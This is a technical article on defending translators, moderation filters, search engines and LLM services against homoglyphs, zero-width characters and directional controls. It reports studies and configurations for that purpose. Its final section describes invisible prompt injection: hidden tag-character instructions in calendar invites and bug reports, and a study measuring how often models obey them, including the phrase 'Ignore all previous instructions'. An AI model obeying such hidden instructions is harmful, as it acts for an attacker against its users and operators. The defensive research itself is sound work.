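Sending these skeletons to a translation model would damage text that nobody had attacked. The model would receive "rnoney" instead of "money", and an account number whose first digit had become a letter. A moderation service would turn the insult "moron" into "rnoron", which may not appear in its classifier's training data. Russian text would become a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, because only some Cyrillic letters have Latin look-alikes.

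A service can still use skeletons to find the right word. It stores a list of important words, such as company names or common insults, along with the skeleton of each. When a word arrives, the service first looks for an exact match in a normal dictionary. If there is none, it compares the word's skeleton with the stored ones. If it finds a match, it passes the word from its list to the model and discards the skeleton.

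The check for an exact match has to come first because "modem" and "modern" share a skeleton. If "modem" were on the list, a program that compared only skeletons would report every use of "modern" as a forgery.

### Gaps in the table

The table has about 6,565 entries, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by paultendo, who develops a program that checks usernames. He found 31 characters that the table and NFKC convert to different letters or digits. Most are decorative versions of I, 0 and 1. Another is the long s, ſ (U+017F), which printers used in the eighteenth century. The table turns it into f because it looks like one, but NFKC turns it into s because it is a form of s. Rewriting text with the table would therefore change "teſt" into "teft".

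He considers the conflict harmless if NFKC runs first, because the 31 entries are then never used. That is reasonable for usernames, since the system stores the converted name. It is less safe for a moderation filter that checks a converted copy while the website displays the original. If someone posts "ſool", readers may take it for "fool", but NFKC converts it to "sool", which doesn't match the insult. The filter should therefore calculate skeletons from the text before NFKC changes it.

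The table is also incomplete. paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* ranks missing characters by how closely their images match Latin letters. The letters l, i and j account for 377 of the 793, because so many scripts contain a character that is little more than a vertical line. Software, not human readers, measured the similarity, and some comparisons are between characters in two different fonts. Many of the missing characters come from scripts that few people use, so limiting the permitted scripts would block them without a longer table.

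The right response to a match depends on the service. Paultendo recommends rejecting the text rather than replacing characters. This works for a new username, because the user can choose another, but a translator that rejected a whole document over one letter would be of little use. Replacement tables also change some legitimate text, so a translator should convert only the words that have failed a check.

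### Drawing the text and reading it back

The third remedy uses OCR instead of tables. The service draws the text as an image, reads it back with OCR and gives the result to its model. If two characters look identical in the image, the OCR program will return the same letter for both, normally the one more common in the expected language.

Boucher and colleagues tested this in 2021 on Facebook's English–French translation model. They reused the altered sentences from their earlier attack, 500 for each of the four kinds of change, and processed them as follows:

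1. They resolved the control sequences in Python.
2. They drew each sentence with the program Pillow in Unifont, a font that covers a very large number of characters.
3. They read the images with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program that they had trained further on Unifont.
4. They gave the recognised text to the translation model.

This defence stopped all the attacks except some that used homoglyphs, but it lowered the BLEU score for unaltered sentences by 6.2%. Scores in the experiment were below 35, so if the drop is relative to the normal score, it is about two points.

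A service needs image reading only for homoglyphs, the group against which the defence was incomplete. Resolving control characters already repairs deletions and reorderings, and a simple deletion rule handles most invisible characters.

The attack was also easier to stop than a real one might be, because the search program had chosen its alterations to damage an undefended translator. An attacker who knew about the OCR step could run the same search against the whole service and look for homoglyphs that Tesseract misreads. The 2021 figures don't measure how well the defence would work against such an attack.

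The main attraction of OCR is that a service can add it to an existing model without retraining. But the service then has to render every text as an image and read it back, even though the great majority contain no homoglyphs. Boucher describes the extra computation as relatively small and expects better OCR to reduce the loss of accuracy, but he accepts that some applications couldn't tolerate either. One compromise is to use OCR only on words that fail another check first. OCR would then be less likely to damage normal text, but the service would miss any homoglyphs that passed the first check.

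The service draws text in its own font, but the reader may have seen it in another, so two characters that differ clearly in Unifont could look the same on a phone.

### Models that use the shapes of letters

A builder can give the model information about what each character looks like, instead of correcting the text. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* tested this in 2019, using an attack program called VIPER. VIPER randomly replaces characters in a text, and the researchers set the probability that each one is replaced. It picks each replacement from up to 20 similar characters.

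The experiments in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* found replacements by comparing images of characters, using their official Unicode names, and adding a single accent mark to each English letter. Most of these changes are visible, unlike swapping a Latin a for a Cyrillic one, so the results cover a broader and cruder kind of attack.

Six people with native or near-native English tried to write down the original sentences after VIPER had replaced characters with look-alikes. Even when each character had an 80% chance of being replaced, they recovered at least 93% of all characters correctly. The accent marks hardly affected them. The language systems did far worse, and their performance fell by up to 82% on individual tasks, which included labelling parts of speech, converting spelling to pronunciation and detecting toxic comments.

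To make a model less sensitive to these changes, the researchers drew each character in a square of 24 by 24 pixels and used the 576 brightness values as its description. A Latin a and a Cyrillic а with the same image therefore get the same description. They built this into ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads words character by character. For comparison, they trained a version that learned its own description of each character from text. That version learned almost nothing about shape, and the characters it placed closest to i were mostly unrelated Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones.

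The study tested three defences: the image descriptions, training on altered text, and correcting characters by rule. Each made the systems considerably more resistant, but none restored performance to its level on unaltered text.

The descriptions take little computation. The study covered Unicode's first 30,000 characters, which requires about 17 million numbers, and a program needs to calculate them only once. Training takes more computation because the builder needs a new model. The researchers halved ELMo's output from 1,024 numbers to 512 to keep the training time manageable for both versions.

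Describing one character at a time doesn't solve the other encoding problems. A zero-width space still takes up a place between two letters, and text with a directional control still reaches the model in its stored order. A model that reads an image of the whole line or page avoids both problems if the program drawing the image handles control characters as the reader's screen does.

Some current products already accept text this way. In the 2026 tests of PDFs described earlier, Google's Gemini appeared to read shorter files as page images but to switch to the stored text in longer ones, so an operator can't assume that a model that can read images will always do so. Those tests concerned hidden text and don't show how accurately Gemini reads homoglyphs or how much processing the images require.

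| Method | Measured accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| OCR before a text model | Stopped most homoglyph attacks; normal BLEU fell by 6.2% | Drawing and reading every text, but no retraining |
| Images of single characters, in ELMo | More resistant, but below normal performance | A small table of images, plus training a new model |

The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so their accuracy figures don't show which method is better. ELMo is also much older and smaller than the models in current services. OCR is the more realistic choice for an operator who buys a model, because only the model's developer can change how the model represents characters.

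### Testing the remedies on a forged name

The fraudulent address from 2000 is a harder case than the Cyrillic one because all its letters are Latin. Domain names are not case-sensitive, so the fraudster could register paypai.com and write it in messages as paypaI.com. In a font where capital I and lower-case l look the same, readers saw "paypal".

The table shows how each remedy should handle this name and four other forgeries, judging by the rules above:

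| Stored word | Mixed-script check | Skeleton compared with "paypal" | Drawing and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, U+0430, y, p, a, l | Flagged | Match | Probably "paypal" |
| All letters in Cyrillic | Not flagged | Match | "paypal" if the OCR expects English |
| paypaI, with a capital I | Not flagged | Match | Depends on the font |
| paypa1, with the digit 1 | Not flagged | Match | Depends on the font |
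| paypai, with a small i | Not flagged | No match | "paypai" |

All three remedies work when "paypal" is written with one Cyrillic а. The script check finds both Latin and Cyrillic, and an English-language service can convert the letter to Latin. The word's skeleton is "paypal", which matches the entry in a list of company names. In most fonts the letter looks like an ordinary a in the image, so the OCR program should return a Latin a.

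The capital I gets past the script check, and OCR is unreliable against it. If the service's font gives capital I a bar at the top and bottom, the OCR program will correctly return "paypaI", and the forgery will reach the model unchanged. If the font draws I and l alike, the program can't tell them apart and could corrupt a legitimate word by choosing the wrong letter.

Only the skeleton comparison correctly handles "PayPaI", where a capital I replaces the final l, and only if the steps run in the right order. The table changes a capital I to l but leaves a small i alone. If the program converts the word to lower case first, it gets "paypai", whose skeleton doesn't match that of "paypal". It should compute the skeletons first and then convert them to lower case.

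The Unicode Consortium advises using lower case for identifiers, which helps if users see the result. If someone forges "paypal" as "paypaI", with a capital I in place of the l, a chat service that displays the name as "paypai" gives its customers a chance to notice the i. A service that uses lower case only for its internal comparison discards the evidence of the forgery, while its customers still see "paypaI".

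In another same-script example, Dilworth's paper demonstrates the method by replacing the i in "this" with a dotless ı. That letter is also Latin, so the script check would pass it, but the skeleton comparison would match it with i.

Boucher considers replacing any word that is in neither a list of names nor the dictionary with a similar dictionary word. He warns that this could create new attacks. It would also corrupt legitimate text, since people's names, new products and technical terms are often missing from dictionaries. For example, it could change the surname Bumham to Burnham.

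A bank can avoid most of this by comparing a new payee name only with names the customer has paid before and names that fraudsters often imitate. If the new name has the same skeleton as one of these but different characters, the bank can show both in a font that distinguishes I, l and 1 and ask the customer which one they meant.

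## Protecting a search engine's index and queries

In 2021, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. Boucher and colleagues then added 250 zero-width joiners (U+200D) to the phrase, which looked the same on screen, and Google returned no results.

Someone who gets an empty page will probably notice and retype the phrase, but a full page of results that an attacker has chosen is harder to spot. *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hidden changes could produce such a page on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, search software that organisations run on their own data.

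The attacker in this threat model can publish websites but can't change the search engine, doesn't know which one the victim will use, and can't make those websites rank above similar ones. The drug seller described earlier fits this description, and gets top results without outranking anyone because no honest page contains the altered name. The altered pages are also unlikely to appear when a regulator searches for the drug in the ordinary way, according to *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

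An attacker can also use the method to hide a document from searches. An organisation that has to publish a court disclosure could put it online with altered text. The document would be public, but people searching for its contents wouldn't find it.

### A test site made from Simple Wikipedia

The researchers copied articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in plain English for children and learners, which had 224,219 articles at the time. They removed the formatting and images and made eight versions of each article. One was unaltered, and the other seven had these changes:

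- a zero-width space (U+200B) between every two characters
- a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) between every two characters
- a zero-width joiner (U+200D) between every two characters
- a random homoglyph in place of each character
- the text stored backwards after a right-to-left override (U+202E), which displays it in the normal order
- an added X followed by a backspace (U+0008)
- an added X followed by a delete character (U+007F).

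Getting Google and Bing to index the site was difficult. The researchers had to find a suitable domain name, supply lists of pages for the crawlers and request indexing. They cut the test to 100 random articles, or 800 pages, and after a year Google hadn't indexed all of them. Bing indexed fewer, even though the researchers launched a second copy of the site and combined the results.

Elasticsearch was easier to test because the researchers could install it (version 8.5.3) and index all the articles themselves. They also tested two milder versions of the attack on it. One put zero-width spaces only in the title, and the other used homoglyphs hand-picked to look as close as possible to the original characters.

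### Three scores

Let x be an ordinary query, x′ the same query with hidden changes, and S(x) the set of pages on the first page of results for x. The study defines three scores:

hiding = 0 if the altered page is in S(x), and 1 if it is not

surfacing = 1 if the altered page is in S(x′), and 0 if it is not

disruption = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|

In the last formula, the upright bars mean the number of pages in a set, and ∩ means the pages that appear in both sets. If the ordinary query returns ten pages and the altered one returns three of them, disruption is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The score ignores the order of the results, so it would be 0 if the same ten pages came back in reverse. It also doesn't show whether the new results are worse.

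For hiding and surfacing, the researchers averaged the scores over all the pages the engine had indexed. A mean hiding score of 0.6 means the ordinary query failed to find 60% of the altered pages.

To measure hiding, they searched for an article's ordinary title among only the pages with one kind of change. This made hiding harder for the attacker than on the open web, where unaltered pages on the same subject would push the altered page further down. To measure surfacing, they searched for the altered title among all eight versions. The search counted as a success if the version with the same change was among the first ten results.

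### What the three engines returned

The table gives the mean scores from Boucher's thesis, which includes the same experiments.

| Change | Google hiding | Google surfacing | Bing hiding | Bing surfacing | Elasticsearch hiding | Elasticsearch surfacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Zero-width space | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-joiner | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.99 |
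| Joiner | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Homoglyphs | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Right-to-left override | 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Backspace | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Delete | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.99 |

When the researchers typed the ordinary title, Google found nearly all the pages with joiners or non-joiners but almost none of the pages with other changes. Boucher concludes that Google already had a defence against those two characters. Google returned the empty results page in 2021, before the researchers reported the fault, so it may have added the defence afterwards. The tests differ too much to be sure, since the first put 250 joiners into a single query.

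Every change hid at least 60% of the pages on Bing, and the three zero-width characters and the homoglyphs hid all of them. Elasticsearch had no effective protection against any of the changes. On Elasticsearch, both milder versions scored 1 for hiding and 0.99 for surfacing, the same as most of the heavier ones.

### Why hiding and surfacing need each other

A high surfacing score isn't a fault by itself. Bing scored 0.98 for unaltered pages, which only means that people who typed an article's title found it. An engine that ignored every hidden change might score 1 for all eight versions of an article, since they would all fit on a page of ten results.

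If an attack scores high on hiding but low on surfacing, almost nobody can find the affected pages. On Google, backspaces hid every page from searches for its ordinary title, but searches for the altered title found only 20% of them. This would suit someone who wanted to bury a court document, but it would be of little use to the drug seller, who needs some people to find the pages.

The seller needs both scores to be high. On Google, right-to-left overrides scored 1 for hiding and 0.98 for surfacing, so searches with the altered title found nearly every page and searches with the ordinary title found none. Homoglyphs did almost as well. On Bing, overrides had a perfect surfacing score, but searches with the ordinary title still found about a fifth of the pages. Non-joiners hid all the pages and surfaced 93% of them, so they would probably have served an attacker better.

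Google's low score of 0.39 for unaltered pages may be a side effect of its defence. Boucher suspects that Google treated the unaltered, joiner and non-joiner versions as copies of one page and showed one at random. Each would then appear about a third of the time, which is close to their scores of 0.39, 0.34 and 0.45.

Elasticsearch's result for zero-width spaces is stranger, because neither query found the altered pages. The researchers infer that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries, but that doesn't easily explain why it found 99% of the pages in the milder version, which also had zero-width spaces in the titles. Elasticsearch may instead have treated each zero-width space as a word break. "Dog" with one between every two letters would then become three one-letter words, which a great many articles would also contain. The milder version put a random number of zero-width spaces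 in each title, which may have left longer fragments that were easier to find.

### How far the results carry over to real searches

Some of the altered pages would have looked wrong to a reader. The homoglyphs used on Google and Bing were random, and many only roughly resembled the original letters. The backspaces and delete characters left visible marks in most web browsers, and the researchers expect real attackers to avoid them. Carefully chosen homoglyphs worked just as well on Elasticsearch, so an attacker there wouldn't need to use text that looks wrong.

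The Google and Bing tests also altered every character of each article, whereas the drug seller would alter only the drug's name. A regulator could still find the page by searching for the illness or an unaltered phrase from the page. Altering more of the page would hide it better but make it more conspicuous to anyone who checked the stored text.

The surfacing tests searched only the researchers' own site. On the open web, a planted page would also have to compete with other results for the altered query. It should have little competition for a rare altered name, but the study didn't measure this. The scores for Bing are less certain than Google's because Bing indexed so few pages.

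Finally, the attack fails against anyone who retypes the name, but long drug names are tedious to type, and the seller doesn't need to fool everyone. The seller can also post a link that runs the altered search.

### Altered questions on the open web

In another experiment, the researchers searched the whole web through Google's and Bing's official APIs. They took 100 yes/no questions from a public collection and made one, three, five, seven or nine changes at random places in each. The table shows how much disruption increased with nine changes, compared with the unaltered questions.

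| Change | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Joiner | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Non-joiner | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Delete | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Zero-width space | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Homoglyph | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Directional control | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Google's results for joiners and non-joiners stayed about the same however many the researchers added, which supports the idea that it had a defence against them. Directional controls had the largest effect on both engines. Adding three of them replaced roughly 90% of Google's results.

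The altered queries returned 26,404 results that the ordinary queries had not. These came from 6,567 websites, most often Wikipedia (1,351 results) and the research network ResearchGate (1,132). So most people who used an altered query by accident would have landed on ordinary websites, but not on the pages they would otherwise have found.

The five odd documents that recurred most often all came from Bing searches with directional controls. One of them appeared in the results for 74 different queries, and its web address had hyphens between the letters. Most of the five contained words broken into single letters, and the address of one included "h-s-i-l-g-n-e", which is "english" backwards. A plausible explanation is that Bing split the altered queries into separate letters and then looked for pages full of separate letters. If so, an attacker might get one page into the results for many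 different altered queries without knowing which hidden characters each query contained.

### Search chatbots in 2023

The researchers gave the same altered titles to Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and to Google's Bard, starting a new chat for each title. Both chatbots searched the web and listed the pages they had used, so the researchers could calculate disruption from those lists.

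They used chrF, a score based on the short sequences of characters that two texts share, to compare the wording of the answers. In the table, a higher number means the answer differs more from the one given for the unaltered title.

| Change | Bing's sources | Bard's sources | Bing's wording | Bard's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Non-joiner | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
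| Joiner | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Right-to-left override | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Backspace | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Delete | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Homoglyphs and overrides changed nearly all the sources. Zero-width spaces changed fewer, and some of that change may be ordinary variation. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and the study doesn't report how much the answers to an unaltered title varied between chats.

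Bard doesn't seem to have the full protection of Google's search engine. Joiners hid only 2% of the test pages from Google Search but changed 23% of Bard's sources. A chatbot's language model processes the question before any search, so a defence inside the search engine may act too late.

The chatbot test measured only disruption, not whether either chatbot would cite a planted page, which is what the drug seller would want. The inputs were also just titles, often only a word or two long, and a longer question would give the model more context.

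Google has since renamed Bard to Gemini, and Microsoft has renamed Bing's chatbot to Copilot. Both companies have also replaced the models, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to AI search in 2026. The researchers published their code and their altered pages follow a simple recipe, so an operator can rerun the three tests on a current system. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) used hidden characters for a different purpose, putting zero-width characters into malicious instructions to get them past filters that look for known patterns.

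### Summaries and plagiarism checks

Search companies also use models that summarise pages, so the researchers attacked three open summarising models with 500 news articles. They called their method the Mikado algorithm, after the game in which players remove sticks from a pile without disturbing the rest:

1. Put a hidden change at every possible place in the article.
2. Make 20 versions, removing 250 of the changes at random from each.
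3. Summarise every version and use BLEU to compare the result with the summary of the original article.
4. Keep the version whose summary is least like the original's, as long as its BLEU score is no higher than 0.1, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when no version meets that limit.

This attack program starts with far more changes than it needs and removes the unnecessary ones, whereas most add changes until the system fails. Removing them leaves less hidden material for a filter to find. An attacker who doesn't mind the extra material can stop after the first step.

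The researchers searched for attacks on one model, then gave the altered articles to the other two. Average BLEU scores stayed below 0.2 on all three models. A low score doesn't always mean a misleading summary. In one example, the original summary began with Michelle MacLaren leaving the film *Wonder Woman*. The summary of the altered article began with her wish to film golden lassos and invisible jets but still mentioned that she and the studio had parted.

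They also pasted 50 famous quotations into the plagiarism checker of Grammarly, a writing tool. It missed every quotation they had altered with zero-width characters, homoglyphs or overrides. They don't report how many it recognised unaltered, so the perfect success rate may slightly overstate how well the attack works.

### Cleaning pages and queries in the same way

A search engine has to convert pages and queries by the same rules. If it cleans only one of them, part of the fault remains:

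| What the engine cleans | Ordinary query finds the altered page | Altered query finds ordinary pages | Altered query favours the planted page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Queries only | No | Yes | No |
| Pages only | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |

Cleaning only queries is quick and needs no change to the index. It stops the drug seller from steering people, but it doesn't make a hidden court document easier to find. Cleaning only pages lets people find the document, but anyone who pastes an altered name into the search box may get no results.

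With both in place, the seller's pages may still rank well, but they have to compete with every other page about the drug instead of being the only results for a secret word.

The conversion steps are those already described, from handling deletions and directional controls to normalisation. Boucher and colleagues suggest the same approach for search engines but admit that homoglyphs are harder to handle. They cite Punycode, which encodes international web addresses in basic Latin characters, as a precedent for mapping unusual characters to common ones. The comparison is limited because Punycode gives "paypal" with a Cyrillic а a different code from the ordinary word, which exposes the forgery in an address bar but wouldn't help a search engine match the two.

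Homoglyphs are also harder to handle in search queries because queries are short. One example in the study is the word "dog" with a Cyrillic letter (U+0501) for the d and a Greek one (U+03BF) for the o, so its three letters come from three alphabets. On a web page, the surrounding sentences would show that the word should be English, but a query containing only this word has no such context.

Skeletons are poor input for a translation model, but they suit a search index because it works by comparing words. The engine can store each word's skeleton in a separate field, convert queries the same way, and search that field when a query word mixes alphabets. It should give these matches less weight than exact ones, because different ordinary words can share a skeleton.

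### An Elasticsearch configuration

Elasticsearch has an optional plugin for Unicode text, called ICU analysis. Elastic's current documentation page, *ICU normalization character filter*, describes the plugin's `icu_normalizer` filter, which converts text to NFC, NFKC or, by default, NFKC_Casefold (written `nfkc_cf`). OpenSearch, which began as a copy of Elasticsearch, has a filter with the same name and default.

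The configuration below creates a new index with this filter. It assumes that the operator has installed the plugin.

```
PUT pages_v2
{
  "settings": {
    "analysis": {
      "char_filter": {
        "keep_non_joiner": {
          "type": "icu_normalizer",
          "name": "nfkc_cf",
          "unicode_set_filter": "[^\\u200C]"
        }
      },
      "analyzer": {
        "clean_text": {
          "tokenizer": "icu_tokenizer",
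          "char_filter": ["icu_normalizer"]
        },
        "clean_persian": {
          "tokenizer": "icu_tokenizer",
          "char_filter": ["keep_non_joiner"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "mappings": {
    "properties": {
      "body":           { "type": "text", "analyzer": "clean_text" },
      "body_persian":   { "type": "text", "analyzer": "clean_persian" },
      "skeletons":      { "type": "text", "analyzer": "whitespace" },
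      "hidden_changes": { "type": "integer" },
      "original":       { "type": "text", "index": false }
    }
  }
}
```

An analyzer is the set of rules that turns text into index terms. Unless the operator names a different analyzer for searching, Elasticsearch applies a field's analyzer to both the pages it indexes and the queries that search that field, so one setting covers both.

The `clean_persian` analyzer leaves the non-joiner alone because Persian spelling needs it. `unicode_set_filter` limits which characters the filter may change, and `[^\\u200C]` means every character except U+200C. This exception also protects non-joiners that an attacker put in the wrong place, so a program has to remove those before the analyzer runs.

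Elasticsearch runs character filters before it splits text into words and token filters afterwards. It offers the normaliser as either kind of filter, but Elastic's *ICU normalization token filter* advises most users to choose the character filter. The order matters for this attack because a token filter can't rejoin "mo" and "ney" once a zero-width space has split "money".

An operator can check the setting by asking Elasticsearch which terms it produces:

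```
GET pages_v2/_analyze
{
  "analyzer": "clean_text",
  "text": "mo\u200Bney"
}
```

Going by Unicode's definition of NFKC_Casefold, the answer should be the single term "money". Other test words should behave as follows:

| Test text | Should match the ordinary word? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| m, o, U+200B, n, e, y | Yes | The filter deletes the zero-width space |
| ｍｏｎｅｙ in full-width letters | Yes | NFKC converts them |
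| U+202E, y, e, n, o, m | No | The filter deletes the control and leaves "yenom" |
| "dog" with U+0501 and U+03BF | No | Normalisation doesn't convert look-alikes |

The last two tests show why the filter isn't enough. A separate program has to resolve deletions and directional controls, deal with look-alikes and calculate the skeletons before the text reaches Elasticsearch. The search page has to send every query through the same program. The `original` field keeps the page's unaltered text for display, and Elasticsearch doesn't search it.

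Elastic's *ICU Normalization Character Filter* already described the filter for version 7.17, an earlier release than the one the researchers tested. Their paper doesn't mention the filter, and their results suggest that they didn't use it, since it should have removed the joiners and non-joiners. The failures on Elasticsearch therefore show what can happen in an ordinary installation, but they don't show that an operator would need new software to do better.

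### Replacing the old index

Changing the rules doesn't change terms that are already in an index. If an operator cleans new pages and all queries but leaves the old pages alone, every altered page from before the change stays hidden. The safest procedure is to build a second index beside the first:

1. Create the new index with the new rules.
2. Take the saved original of each page, run it through the cleaning program and add it to the new index. Send newly crawled pages to both indexes in the meantime.
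3. Run a set of ordinary and altered queries on both indexes and compare the results.
4. Switch searches to the new index and keep the old one until it is clear that nothing has gone wrong.

Elasticsearch's `_reindex` command copies documents from one index to another. The new index applies its own analyzer to them, so this repairs zero-width spaces. But the copy doesn't pass through a cleaning program outside Elasticsearch, so reversed text would stay reversed. To fix that, the operator has to feed the originals in again, or crawl the pages again if nobody kept them.

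The fourth step can be almost instant. If the search page asks for an alias such as `pages` instead of a particular index, the operator only has to point that alias at the new one:

```
POST _aliases
{
  "actions": [
    { "remove": { "index": "pages_v1", "alias": "pages" } },
    { "add":    { "index": "pages_v2", "alias": "pages" } }
  ]
}
```

Rebuilding a large index can take a long time, so an operator can first scan the saved pages for directional controls and for zero-width characters inside ordinary words, then convert the pages that contain them before the rest. The worst-affected pages then stay hidden for less time. The scan won't find pages with homoglyphs unless it also checks for mixed alphabets.

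### Duplicates, rankings and warnings

Once the engine has cleaned every page, copies that differed only in hidden characters are identical. The engine can find them by calculating a short fingerprint of each page's cleaned text and grouping pages whose fingerprints match. Otherwise, someone could fill the first page of results with ten copies of a page, each with a different hidden change.

The engine then has to choose which copy to show. If it chooses at random, as Google may have done in the 2023 tests, an attacker could copy a news article, add a few joiners and sometimes take the real article's place. The engine should prefer the copy that needed the fewest suspicious changes and, if copies tie, the one from the better-established site. Fingerprints match only exact copies, so the engine also needs a near-duplicate check to catch attackers who change a visible word.

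The `hidden_changes` field in the configuration stores the number of suspicious changes that the cleaning program made to a page. A search engine could use this number to lower the page's ranking. The count should exclude characters that the page's language or emoji require, and a few stray zero-width spaces shouldn't affect the ranking.

Even a well-designed penalty for hidden characters can hurt innocent people. If readers can comment on a page, a competitor could post hidden characters there to push the page down the rankings. The penalty could also affect authors who mark their own work with invisible characters. The engine should count hidden characters only in the main text and have a person review heavily altered pages before it imposes a large penalty.

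A warning is easier to add to an existing engine. Boucher and colleagues suggest highlighting the suspicious characters in the search box or showing a message, and they think a simple pattern search would detect them. A search page can also clean the query, show results for the cleaned version and tell the user that the original contained hidden characters, much as it does with a spelling mistake. Even though the results are already safe, the message gives the user a reason to distrust the post or website they copied the query from. A Persian user shouldn't see it every time a query contains a correctly placed non-joiner.

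Someone tracing the drug seller's websites, however, would want every page that contains the altered name and none of the legitimate ones. The engine's operator can keep a second index of uncleaned text for this purpose and limit access to staff and approved researchers. If the public could search the uncleaned text, the attack would work again, because the seller could link to such a search.

In an AI search service, the language model often writes the search query. The service should sanitise the user's question before the model reads it, the model's query before the search runs, and each returned page before the model uses it to write an answer.

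## What cleaning can and cannot do for services built on large language models

In December 2025, Google began using Gemini, its general language model, to translate text in Google Translate. The rollout began in the United States and India and covered translation between English and nearly 20 languages, according to Yao (2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*).

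The translation models in the 2021 tests could only translate, so hidden characters could only make them slow or wrong. A general language model can also answer questions, write programs and follow instructions, and it receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's text in a single stream. If the stranger's text contains an instruction, the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. In an assistant that can read email or run programs, prompt injection can do far more damage than a bad translation.

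The older problem of hidden and look-alike characters remains. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) reports a small test in which such characters got harmful requests past the safety training of open models.

An attacker can write an instruction in invisible characters, disguise it as part of the service's own conversation format, or write it in plain words. Cleaning works well against invisible characters, only partly against the disguise, and hardly at all against plain words.

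### Instructions that readers can't see

Tag characters include an invisible counterpart for every basic Latin letter, so they can spell out sentences that are invisible on screen. Riley Goodside discovered that ChatGPT would follow instructions hidden this way, and OpenAI fixed the fault, according to *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

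Hidden text can reach a model without the victim pasting it. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" but also contains hidden text, which Gemini reads when the victim asks about the event. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a similar attack on Jules, Google's programming assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in a public bug report, and Jules might then add malicious code to the program it was repairing.

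*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow invisible instructions. It added a hidden instruction to give a different answer to each of 30 trivia questions. Half of the altered questions encoded the instruction in tag characters, and the other half used long runs of zero-width characters.

He also varied how much help the model had. In some tests it got no hint that the question contained anything hidden, while in others the operator's instructions named the hidden characters or gave full rules for decoding them. He ran every test with and without a tool that let the model run Python programs. With five models and at least three repeats, this produced 8,308 graded answers.

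The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over all the altered questions.

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Access to Python helped so much because the models could write a short program to decode the characters, which is much easier than decoding them directly.

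These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page, because most of the tests included hints, and the author of a web page can't normally add decoding rules to the operator's instructions. Without hints, the models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden instructions when they had no tool, and 0% to 11% when they had one. An attacker could supply the hints in some systems, such as those that load tool descriptions written by outsiders.

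A rate of 11% is still too high for an assistant that can spend money. The study also didn't include Gemini, and Rehberger reports that the latest Gemini models when he ran his test followed instructions written in tag characters quite reliably.

The wording of the hidden instruction seemed to matter too. When it began "Ignore all previous instructions", Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often, but Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. Graves suggests that the commanding tone may have overridden Sonnet's safety training. A simpler explanation is that every test with that wording included full decoding rules, while some tests with milder wording included no hints, which would lower their average.

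### Why the two providers' models differed

When given Python and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters.

Graves thinks the companies' tokenisers may treat the characters differently, though he didn't inspect them. Rehberger's posts suggest another explanation. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, he writes that, to his knowledge, OpenAI was the only provider that dealt with tag characters in the model or its programming interface. If OpenAI removes them before they reach the model, GPT-5.2 couldn't decode them even with Python, and its near-zero result would reveal little about the model itself because it would be measuring OpenAI's filter.

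Either way, an operator who switches providers can't assume that the new model will resist the same characters as the old one.

### Removing hidden instructions

A filter that removes only tag characters leaves other ways to hide a message. In *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), the cybersecurity company FireTail warns that text hidden inside an emoji can get past human reviewers, who see only the emoji. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that any two invisible characters are enough to encode a message of any length.

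The filter should therefore list the invisible characters it allows and remove all others, as the rules described earlier mostly do. If it accepted any tag characters after a black flag emoji, an attacker could hide a whole paragraph in them, so it has to check the entire sequence against the few valid flag sequences.

Graves recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages create instead of deleting every zero-width character. In his tests, a 12-character instruction became 96 zero-width characters in a row, which no legitimate text needs.

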